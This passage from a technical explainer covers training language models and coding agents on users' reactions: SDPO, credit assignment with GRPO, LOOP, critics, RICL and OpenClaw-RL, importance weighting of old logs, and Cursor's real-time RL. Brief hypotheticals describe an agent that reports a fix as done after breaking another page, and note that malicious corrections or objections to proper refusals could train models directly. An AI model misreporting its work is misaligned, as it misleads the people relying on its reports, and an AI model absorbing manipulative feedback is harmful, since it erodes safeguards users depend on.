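The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the first, the logarithm is the negative of the advantage that $v$ would have, and $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v) = \pi_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)$. The gradient is therefore

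$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A_i(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)\big]$$

Reducing the loss means moving against this gradient, which is exactly the policy gradient update with $A_i$ as the advantage.

Suppose that after "YES" the model either writes a comma, with probability 0.60, or ends the answer, with probability 0.40. The complaint changes these probabilities to 0.03 and 0.97, so the comma has an advantage of −3.00 and ending the answer has one of +0.89. The distillation loss uses both advantages. The policy gradient uses only the advantage of the token that the model wrote, here the comma, but averaged over many sampled answers it gives the same gradient. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the policy gradient, which takes less compute. It needs only another pass over the existing text, without a reward model or a second answer.

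Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the answer before them. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes an email and the user then asks, "What is 27*4?" The advantages are close to zero throughout the email, because the new question has no bearing on how the email should be written. The method therefore filters out some of the irrelevant follow-ups by itself, although changes of topic sometimes produce slightly positive advantages.

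### Does it maximise the user's reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect SDPO to the usual goal of maximising a reward that the user has in mind but never states. Their argument makes two idealised assumptions:

1. The user chooses her next message $o$ with a probability proportional to $p(o \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$, where $p(o \mid x)$ is how likely the message was before she saw the answer. Messages that bring her a higher reward are thus exponentially more likely.
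2. The hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule, so that $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o)$ is proportional to $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,p(o \mid x, y)$.

For the whole answer, averaged over the messages that the user might send, the advantage is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the user's average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret this as SDPO implicitly maximising her hidden reward, and they stress that the assumptions are strong.

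Even under these assumptions, an answer with a higher reward can have a lower advantage, because $Z(x,y)$ depends on the answer as well as the prompt. In DPO, $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels out.

The second assumption also describes complaints poorly. A user is likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a wordy answer and unlikely to write it after a plain "YES". By Bayes' rule, the complaint should therefore make the wordy answer more probable. SDPO needs the complaint to make that answer less probable, which can happen because the prompt asks the model to use the message as guidance, not to work out which answer came before it. The case for SDPO therefore depends on how well models follow this instruction, which has to be tested by experiment.

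Luo and colleagues' method does apply Bayes' rule in the literal direction. They put the feedback an answer received before the prompt and train the model to reproduce that answer. Given a complaint, a model trained this way would write the sort of answer that gets such complaints. To get a good answer, one gives the model praise instead, for example that the code is correct, efficient and compact. The method can train on good, bad and mixed feedback, and in pilot experiments it matched or beat strong methods that use numerical rewards.

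### Results on logged conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on conversations from *WildFeedback*. About 14,000 of the conversations contained a follow-up message, and these supplied around 50,000 interactions, each made up of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. The table shows each model's scores before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
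|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

All four models improved on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, 8.2 points, but its score fell on ArenaHard's difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-up messages less reliably. They also chose the learning rate using Qwen3-4B, so tuning may explain part of its large gain. Most of the other gains are between 0 and 3 points, and the paper gives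 no margins of error for them.

The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but SDPO was designed to train a model on its own answers. Applying it to text that Qwen3 might never have written makes the gradient biased. The experiment is therefore limited evidence of how well the method would work in its intended use, where a deployed model learns from reactions to its own answers. The improvement doesn't come from copying the logged answers, however. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

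Training Qwen3-8B on the same number of random WildChat conversations, instead of the ones selected for *WildFeedback*, still raised its AlpacaEval score slightly, from 49.3 to 50.7, but lowered its score on the hard prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. SDPO can therefore work with unfiltered data, but it works better when the conversations are selected for containing feedback.

Some informative reactions should not affect the weights. If a user objects to a proper refusal and the objection makes a refusal less likely in hindsight, SDPO will train the model to refuse less. Peng and colleagues corrected such cases before training, but SDPO has no equivalent step. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO cannot distinguish harmless feedback from manipulation, and suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt.

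### Adapting to one user

A reaction that is valid for one person can also be wrong for others. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for a draft email to be more formal, and SDPO penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick". If the same model serves everyone, its emails would also become a little more formal for people who prefer casual ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this effect to personalise a model by training it for a single user.

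They tested this with simulated users. Qwen3-8B played a person who wanted concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow, and Qwen3-4B learned online from its reactions to each summary. The trained model's summaries beat the original's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In a longer test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

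In each test, the model that played the user also judged the results. It followed written instructions about what to like and reacted to every answer, whereas real users often say nothing and may not know what they want until they see it. The tests show that SDPO can pick up a consistent preference quickly, and that the answers don't always follow the model's old habits, but it would probably learn more slowly from people. A provider would also need separate weights for each user, or for each group with similar tastes, to keep one person's preferences from changing everyone else's answers.

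## Deciding which of an agent's actions earned the feedback

SDPO can trace a complaint to a comma in the preceding answer, but a coding agent's mistake may have happened many actions before the feedback. Suppose the agent takes forty actions to fix the date parser. It searches the repository, reads a dozen files, corrects the parser at action 22, and at action 27 changes a shared date function that the login page also uses. It then runs the parser's tests, which pass, and reports that the bug is fixed. The developer finds the login page broken and reverts the whole patch. Most of the forty actions were fine, but the revert gives all of them the same negative feedback.

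Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to a result. In the simplest policy gradient, all the actions in an attempt share one advantage, so her revert makes the correct parser edit less likely along with the harmful change. Over many tasks, such errors partly cancel out. Agents read files in both successful and failed attempts, so training pushes that habit in both directions, but careless changes to shared functions occur mostly in failures, so training discourages them. Cancelling out the errors takes many attempts, and more when each attempt is long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck and counts 31 methods designed at least partly for agents.

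Giving every action in an attempt the same verdict also rewards whatever tends to accompany success, even for irrelevant reasons. In the conference talk *Learning on the job*, Feng (2026) describes a training run in which network faults made about 10% of tool calls fail. The model's responses became steadily shorter, although the reward contained no penalty for length, because longer attempts had more chances to hit a fault and earn nothing. If every fault had caused the whole attempt to fail, an attempt with ten tool calls would have avoided faults 35% of the time, and one with forty only 1.5% of the time.

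### Starting again from the same state

The provider can reset a simulated environment, so every attempt at a task faces the same bug and the same check. The attempts' rewards then differ only because of what the agent did and any randomness in the environment.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, uses these repeated attempts to estimate the advantage. If $G$ attempts at one task earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

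$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the agent tries the parser fix four times and only the first attempt passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Some programs divide by $G-1$ to compute the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the group size and the variety of rewards among the factors that affect the estimate. If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero.

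GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't directly identify the action that decided the outcome. Comparing attempts still helps to isolate that action. If all four attempts begin with the same search, the updates to that search cancel because the advantages add up to zero. The remaining updates come from differences between the attempts, such as a change to the shared function that only the failed attempts made.

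Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained an agent in this way in AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps, including email, payments and music. The agent writes Python code to call the apps, reads the output, and then continues. A typical request is to pay back two friends for a trip after finding the amounts in their text messages. The reward is the share of automatic tests that the attempt passes. These tests check that the agent made the requested changes and changed nothing else. A check of this kind would have caught the broken login page.

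The researchers started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and used only 24 scenarios, with three variants of each. The agent made six attempts at every task, with up to 40 interactions per attempt. Their method, LOOP (leave-one-out proximal policy optimization), compares each of $K$ attempts with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} r_i$$

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1 for the success and −0.33 for each failure. The formula for these advantages is the same as GRPO's without the division by the standard deviation, apart from a constant factor.

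The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed. Tasks in the harder set need more complex sequences of actions and include apps the agent never saw in training. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the older algorithm that LOOP builds on. It normally uses a critic, a second network that predicts rewards.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 39.2 | 21.0 |
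| OpenAI o1, without this training | 61.9 | 36.7 |
| PPO with a learned critic | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| LOOP, rewards divided by standard deviation | 61.9 | 39.8 |
| LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 |

LOOP scored about nine points lower on the ordinary tasks when it divided advantages by the standard deviation. Lambert explains that this division introduces a bias by enlarging the advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts end the same way. With eight attempts, it doubles the advantages if half of them succeed and triples them if only one does. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had more to learn from tasks it could solve some of the time.

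The gap between LOOP and GRPO may also arise because GRPO made one update for each set of attempts, while LOOP made several. By the later updates, the model has changed slightly since it made the attempts, so LOOP stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen past a set margin, and applies a similar limit to decreases. Applying this limit to each token gave the score of 71.3, while applying it to each turn gave 64.1 and to the whole attempt gave 53.3. With a single limit for the attempt, a large change in one token can stop the agent from learning from any of its forty actions. Each score comes from testing one selected checkpoint five times, so the margins of error don't cover differences between training runs.

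Although each reward applied to a whole attempt, the agent learned useful habits within attempts. It consulted the apps' documentation about 60% more often, used "assuming" and related words about 30 times less often in its reasoning, and gave up after a failed call about a third as often. Its attempts also stayed varied. After training, it succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts at one task, and 94 of those successes used a unique sequence of calls. This variety gives GRPO and LOOP different attempts to compare.

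Resets also let the agent restart partway through a task. In *Internalizing Agency from Reflective Experience*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) have the model review a failed attempt, name the step where it went wrong and write short advice for the next try. The system resets the environment, replays the original actions up to that step, and lets the model choose again with the advice in view. The model then learns by imitation to make the better choice without the advice. For the date parser, the system would replay actions 1 to 26 and have the agent try something else at action 27. If several such branches succeeded and several repeats of the original action failed, that would be strong evidence that the original action 27 was a mistake. The researchers report gains of up to 14% in the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 128 tries. All of the benchmarks they used can be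 reset.

### When the task happens only once

Such experiments aren't possible with a developer's request. Once she has seen the first patch, she knows more about the problem and may have changed the code herself. The agent may also have done something irreversible, such as emailing a customer or deleting records. A provider could copy the repository and run the agent again in private, but it wouldn't find out how she would have reacted to the other patches. Feng makes the same point about customer support, where the record of a conversation doesn't show what the customer would have said to a different reply. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that AppWorld lacks ambiguous requests, clarifying questions and temporary faults, all of which are common in deployment.

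With only one attempt in the group, the group mean equals that attempt's reward, so GRPO's numerator is always zero and the agent learns nothing. Training therefore needs another way to estimate the expected reward.

A critic can supply it. This network predicts the final reward from the situation at each step, so it needs only one attempt at each task. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction at step $t$ and the only reward comes at the end, a simple estimate of an action's advantage is

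$$\hat{A}_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with the actual reward in place of the last prediction. For the parser fix, a critic might produce these (invented) chances that the developer keeps the patch:

| Point in the attempt | Predicted chance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | 0.60 | |
| Agent has read the relevant files | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Agent corrects the parser | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| Agent changes the shared function | 0.40 | −0.45 |
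| Developer reverts the patch | 0 | −0.40 |

The changes add up to −0.60, the difference between the actual reward and the initial prediction. The parser edit gets credit even though the attempt failed, and the edit to the shared function gets much of the blame. But this works only if the critic already predicts lower rewards after edits to shared functions, which it would have to learn from earlier reverts. In AppWorld, PPO with a critic did worse than all the methods that compared repeated attempts. It also needed more tuning and trained less stably. Developers' verdicts are scarcer and noisier than AppWorld's tests, so a critic would probably be harder to train in deployment.

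Subtracting the average reward of a batch of different tasks from each attempt's reward is much simpler. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if the developer keeps the patch and 0 otherwise. Half of the requests are typo fixes, which developers keep 95% of the time, and half are hard bugs, for which they keep 35% of the patches. The average reward is 0.65. A kept typo fix gets an advantage of +0.35, although nearly every attempt would have earned it, and a failure on a hard bug gets −0.65, although most attempts fail. The gradient is still right on average, but it is noisy, and every action in an attempt gets the same credit.

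RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) goes further and uses the reward itself as the advantage, with no baseline subtracted. The RLinf team tried to reproduce the training of Cursor's code-completion model. Each request gets one suggestion, which the user accepts or rejects, so assigning credit is much easier than dividing it among forty actions. The team used PPO without a critic and relied on PPO's limits to keep the noisy updates small. They did not have enough real users, so they had DeepSeek-V3.1 score the completions from 0 to 10. The average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about twenty times its size that had not had this training. DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge.

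### Judging actions in retrospect

A person who saw the broken login page could look back through the log and point to action 27 without running anything again. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model do this. Its method, RICL, gives a reviewing model the part of the attempt that followed an action, including the rewards, and the reviewer writes feedback $f_t$ on that action alone. The agent's model then reads the feedback, and the change in the action's probability gives the advantage:

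$$\hat{A}(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, f_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} + \beta \log Z(s_t)$$

The last term is the same for every action in that situation, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. SDPO uses a similar ratio for each token in an answer, with the user's message instead of the reviewer's feedback.

The researchers tested the estimate in a simulated corridor, where an agent must fetch a key at one end before opening a door at the other. The corridor is simple enough that they could calculate the true advantages. RICL came close to these with about 10 attempts, while averaging rewards across attempts took about 1,000. In four tasks from BabyAI, a grid world described in text, training with RICL needed roughly a tenth as many steps as PPO with a language model. RICL still worked on one BabyAI task when the researchers made 30% of the feedback wrong.

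They also prove that for any two policies there is some reward for which this formula gives the advantage. But this would be equally true if the feedback were bad advice, so the proof doesn't show that the reward is the one the user cares about. The experiments used worlds with a short list of possible actions, whereas a coding agent can write almost anything. After the first stage of training, the researchers switched to the environment's real rewards to improve the results. Even 10 attempts are more than a developer provides.

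### OpenClaw-RL

A system can also score each action as soon as its immediate result is visible. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer and works with their files. It is designed for tasks that come from a user and happen once, whereas *ClawGym* (2026) trains similar agents in sandboxes, with eight attempts at each task.

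The assistant runs on the user's computer, but the model runs on a server. Whenever the assistant needs another action, it sends the server a request containing what happened after the previous action, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. This is the next-state signal, and the user's computer needs no special software to report it. The server sorts requests by session and separates main turns from side turns, such as organising the assistant's memory. It answers both, but only main turns can become training data.

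Serving the model, running the environment, judging actions and training all happen in parallel, so the model can answer the user's next request while the judge is still scoring the previous action. In the experiments with personal assistants, training started whenever 16 samples had accumulated, and the server switched to the new weights only at fixed points so that nobody received output from a half-updated model. The setup used four GPUs for training, two for serving and two for judging.

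The judge is a language model that reads an action and the next state and votes +1, −1 or 0. The system can run it several times and take the majority vote. Its instructions are to vote +1 for thanks, a move to the next step or a successful tool result, −1 for an error, a repeated request or any request for a change, and 0 for an ambiguous reaction. Wang and colleagues call this part of the method GRPO, but each prompt has only one response, so they use the vote itself as the advantage. A routine success therefore gets the same credit as a surprising one.

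These rules would score the parser fix wrongly. The state after action 27 is a message that the edit succeeded, so the harmful change gets +1. The developer's complaint follows the agent's final report, so the report gets −1. A judge that looks only one step ahead misses harm that appears later, which a reviewer who reads the whole attempt could catch. Counting every request for a change as a failure is also questionable, since the developers in Baumann and colleagues' logs corrected the agent in many sessions that went well.

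If the next state contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Change only the parser and leave shared functions alone." The system then measures how the hint changes the model's token probabilities, as SDPO does with the user's raw message. For tasks with a known answer, the judge is instructed not to reveal the answer in the hint, so that the model learns an approach instead of a result.

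Training adds the two signals together. At token position $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = w_{\text{vote}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{vote}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}}$$

with both weights set to 1. The hint term considers the $k$ tokens that the model found most likely at that position, a set called $S_i$, with $k=4$ in the main experiments. Each token $v$ in the set gets the advantage

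$$A_v = w_v \cdot \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{\pi(v \mid s, h, y_{<i})}{\pi(v \mid s, y_{<i})},\, -C,\, C\right)$$

where $s$ is the prompt, $h$ the hint, $y_{<i}$ the earlier tokens of the response, and $w_v$ the token's original probability, rescaled so that the four add up to 1. The clip limits the effect of any one token. With $C=1$, the log ratio of −3.00 for the comma in "YES, water is wet" would count as −1. If $\rho_v$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response, the hint loss is

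$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}} = \sum_{v \in S_i} \max\big(-A_v\,\rho_v,\; -A_v\,\text{clip}(\rho_v,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\big)$$

This is PPO's limit again. The loss stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability beyond 28%, or a decrease beyond 20%.

A poor hint can make the model's distribution so different that training becomes unstable. The judge therefore writes up to three hints, and the system picks the one that keeps the most of the model's original top tokens:

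$$h^* = \arg\max_h \sum_i \big|S_i \cap S_i^h\big|$$

where $S_i^h$ is the set of top tokens with the hint. Suppose the model's four likeliest next words are "edit", "open", "run" and "search". A hint that keeps three of them scores 3 at that position, and a hint that replaces all but "edit" scores 1. The rule makes training steadier but favours mild corrections, since a hint with no effect at all would have a perfect overlap. The only safeguard against useless hints is the judge's earlier decision that the correction was worth extracting.

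### Ten sessions with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the personal assistant with three users, all played by Qwen3-32B: a student doing school mathematics homework, a teaching assistant grading it, and a teacher commenting on it. The teaching assistant wanted detailed comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm ones. According to the main text, the student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, but the prompt in the appendix has the student ask for clear explanations, not for help hiding AI use.

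The first message in each session never mentioned these wishes. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the model's first response satisfied the user three sessions in a row. They also tested Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store notes about the user and add them to the prompt without changing the weights. The table gives average numbers of sessions over five trials:

| Method | Three users share one model | Separate model for each user |
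|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The figure of about 10.3 sessions comes only from simulated users, who reacted reliably and wanted things that are easy to recognise in a text. It also applies only when the three users shared a model. With separate models, training the weights was no faster than storing notes, though it avoids the longer prompts that notes require. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three goals are related. A shared model also learns from three users' reactions in the same period, which may explain some of the difference. Developers who want opposite things could slow each other down, but the experiment didn't include any.

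Hints carry more information than votes but come less often, which may be why they did so badly alone. How much they help also depends heavily on the rule for selecting them. With a 32-billion-parameter model, votes alone took 15.8 sessions, votes with well-chosen hints took 12.5, and votes with randomly chosen hints took 16.1, so the random hints didn't help. For the original model, using the two most likely tokens at each position instead of four raised the average from 10.3 sessions to 20.2, while using twenty lowered it only to 9.8. When the hint term used only the token the model had written, as SDPO's policy gradient does, the average was 31.0. That version is noisier, which matters in batches of 16. A larger judge made almost no difference.

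The researchers also applied step scores to agents in environments that can be reset, using eight attempts at each task. There, the reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_{t,j}$$

where $o$ is the outcome of the whole attempt and $v_{t,1}, \dots, v_{t,m}$ are the judge's votes on that step. To get advantages, they compare the seventh action of one attempt with the seventh actions of the others, because similar situations are hard to identify automatically. By action 7, though, one attempt may be editing the parser while another is still searching for it. Even so, step scores raised the result from 0.19 to 0.25 in a test of tool use on competition mathematics. In a test of operating a computer through its screen, the result rose only from 0.31 to 0.33, and the researchers measured it on the tasks used for training.

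Clipping the log ratios mattered in longer runs. In the tool-use setting, responses kept getting longer. By the end, without clipping, half of them hit the length limit; with clipping, a fifth did. Wang and colleagues warn that a live system would also need to filter out misleading or malicious corrections, since the model could otherwise be trained directly on them.

Cursor used a related technique for Composer 2.5, whose attempts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. For example, an agent might call a tool that doesn't exist, get a "Tool not found" error and then make hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at the faulty turn, then trains the model to match, without the reminder, the probabilities it produces with it. Only that turn receives the extra update, while the ordinary reward still covers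 the whole attempt. This avoids blaming later actions for the mistake, but someone or something must first identify the faulty turn. Cursor doesn't report how much the technique contributed to the model's results.

### What delay changes

A tool's output arrives within seconds, but a developer may not look at the agent's work for hours. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents work longer on their own, feedback will become less frequent but "crisper", because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. If forty actions go into one long task instead of four short ones, the agent can end up with one verdict instead of four. The longer wait also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the verdict, such as a colleague fixing the same bug first.

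The final outcome can correct premature judgements of single steps. Suppose the agent deletes the old date parser, runs the tests, sees them fail, and then writes a better parser that passes. A judge of single steps might give the deletion −1. The developer sees only the finished patch and keeps it, which gives an outcome score of +1. Adding the outcome to the step scores, as Wang and colleagues do, only partly corrects the mistake, because the deletion gets 1 − 1 = 0 while a step the judge scored +1 gets 1 + 1 = 2. Training could still teach the agent to patch old code when it should replace it.

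## Old logs, fresh interactions and continuous retraining

A provider may release a new version of the agent before a developer reverts the old version's patch, so her feedback concerns a model no longer in use. Even feedback from honest, attentive users becomes outdated, because a log contains reactions only to what an earlier model did. If the old agent always edited the shared date function, the log can't show how developers would have reacted to a patch that left it unchanged.

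### Reweighting an old log

Suppose the old agent responded to 90% of vague bug reports by editing the code at once (A) and to the other 10% by asking a question first (B). Developers approved of 60% of the immediate edits and 80% of the questions. A new version edits at once 10% of the time and asks first 90% of the time, and the provider wants to predict its approval rate before releasing it.

The log's average approval, 62%, describes only the old agent. To predict the new one's result, the provider can give each logged case a weight. Let $\mu(y)$ be the old agent's probability of response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new agent's, and $r(y)$ the reward. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ gives

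$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\rho(y)\,r(y)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

This technique is importance weighting, and $\rho$ is the importance ratio. Here it is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for A and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for B. A typical log of 100 cases has 90 of A with 54 approvals and 10 of B with 8 approvals, so the estimate is

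$$\frac{54 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 8 \times 9}{100} = \frac{6 + 72}{100} = 0.78$$

That matches the new agent's true rate, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8. But the estimate depends almost entirely on ten cases. Each extra approval of B raises it by 0.09, compared with about 0.001 for A. Its standard error is 0.24, whereas 100 fresh interactions with the new agent would give 0.04, and an unusual log could produce an estimate above 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases prevents estimates above 1 and lowers the standard error to about 0.11, but introduces a small bias.

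The effective sample size, $(\sum \rho)^2 / \sum \rho^2$, is a common measure of how useful a reweighted log is. For these 100 cases it is about 12. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a general rule that an old sample's contribution decays exponentially with the divergence between the old model and the new one. The paper's method therefore lowers the priority of attempts as they age.

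Importance weighting can't help with responses the old agent never tried, because the ratio would have zero in its denominator. It also corrects only for changes in the agent's choices, so if the product has since attracted more demanding developers, the weighted estimate still reflects the earlier ones.

Training can use the same weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) distinguishes the sampler, which produced the data, from the learner, the model in training. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the corrected policy gradient is

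$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(x,y)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Long outputs are much harder to reuse because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the new model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the weight of a 1,000-token output is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. A few outputs then dominate the update, even though the two models differ very little at any single token. An agent's attempt at a bug fix can be far longer than 1,000 tokens.

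*VESPO* (2026) describes weighting each token separately as a compromise. In the example, every token would get a weight of 1.01, but this ignores whether the new model would have written the earlier tokens. Taking the 1,000th root of the product also gives 1.01, as a single weight for the whole output, but makes the estimate biased. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists other methods, which cap the ratios, ignore tokens with extreme ratios, or choose which past outputs to reuse by their age and reward. Capping reduces noise but adds bias. In the example with A and B, capping B's weight at 2 and dividing by the total weight gives an estimate of 0.73 instead of 0.78, and an extra approval of B then moves it by 0.07.

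The provider also needs the old model's probabilities to compute importance ratios. Public chat logs usually contain only text, so researchers who train on another company's logged answers, as in the SDPO experiments, generally can't compute these ratios. Even data from the newest version may be slightly off-policy, because providers often generate outputs with one program and train with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same model weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the importance ratio is the product of two factors, one for this mismatch and one for the effect of later updates. To separate the two factors, the provider needs the training program's probabilities under the old model weights.

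Old data measurably harm training within a single run. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch of outputs rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) found that with older data, training was less stable and the model's outputs lost variety faster.

### Does fresh data make a better model?

Online training reduces the need for these corrections by generating new outputs as the model changes. Most comparisons of online and offline training have used rewards from outside deployment, so they measure the effect of the outputs' age, not whether users or annotators are better judges of them.

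*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled comparison from Google DeepMind. A large "gold" preference model labeled pairs of answers from four public datasets. The offline method trained a small language model directly on those labeled pairs. The online method used them to train a preference model, which then judged new answers from the language model as it improved. Both methods used the same loss. The online models won more often at almost any given distance from the starting model, and their best results were also better. This was surprising because the online method had no extra preference data.

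The researchers then tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. To check whether the online method did better because it saw more varied answers, they shuffled everything an online run had generated and trained offline on it. This helped little, except on one dataset, where it closed much of the gap. Offline training on pairs generated by the finished online model also did badly, so low-quality answers weren't the main problem. Larger language models didn't remove the gap either.

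A more promising clue is that offline training made even the winning answers less likely. The loss depends only on how likely the two answers in a pair are relative to each other, so it can fall while both become less likely. The model then more often writes other answers, which nobody has judged. An online method would sample and judge such answers in its next batch. Tang and colleagues don't claim to have fully explained the gap. Outside the tests of model size, their language models had only 770 million parameters. They also found that the data needn't be perfectly fresh. Shuffling the online data slightly did no harm, but shuffling it more made performance markedly worse.

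Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested newer models and measured how fresh the data must be. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the copy that generated answers received the latest weights. In the offline condition, that copy kept its original weights throughout. They trained some models on mathematics, with an automatic check as the reward, and others on requests from WildChat, with a reward model scoring the answers. The WildChat requests came from real users, but the training did not use those users' reactions. The table gives accuracy on Math500 for the mathematics models and scores from a GPT-4o judge for the WildChat models.

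| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The offline run also used the model's own answers, so it did worse because those answers were old, not because they were in another author's style. Refreshing the weights every 100 updates matched online training on mathematics (58.9) but made training unstable on the WildChat requests. The online models also learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher, so Lanchantin and colleagues selected versions by a reward adjusted for length.

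Answers from a different model can be even less useful. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from DPO on answers written by aya-3B. Training on its own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), five native speakers of Norwegian compared models, and on-policy training preserved fluency better than imitation of translated text. This comparison doesn't show whether on-policy training also preserves fluency better than offline reinforcement learning.

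A provider with an old log of users' reactions can still train online by fitting a reward model to the log, as Peng and colleagues did with WildReward, and using it to score new answers. But in the DeepMind experiments, preference models became less accurate as the language model's answers grew less like those the preference models were trained on. Although new answers are easy to generate, the provider has to show them to people to find out what people think of them.

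### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor does this with Composer, the coding agent that it first trains in simulated copies of its product. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described the process, which Cursor calls real-time RL and had first used for its code-completion model, Tab. A cycle has four stages:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
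2. Training uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights.
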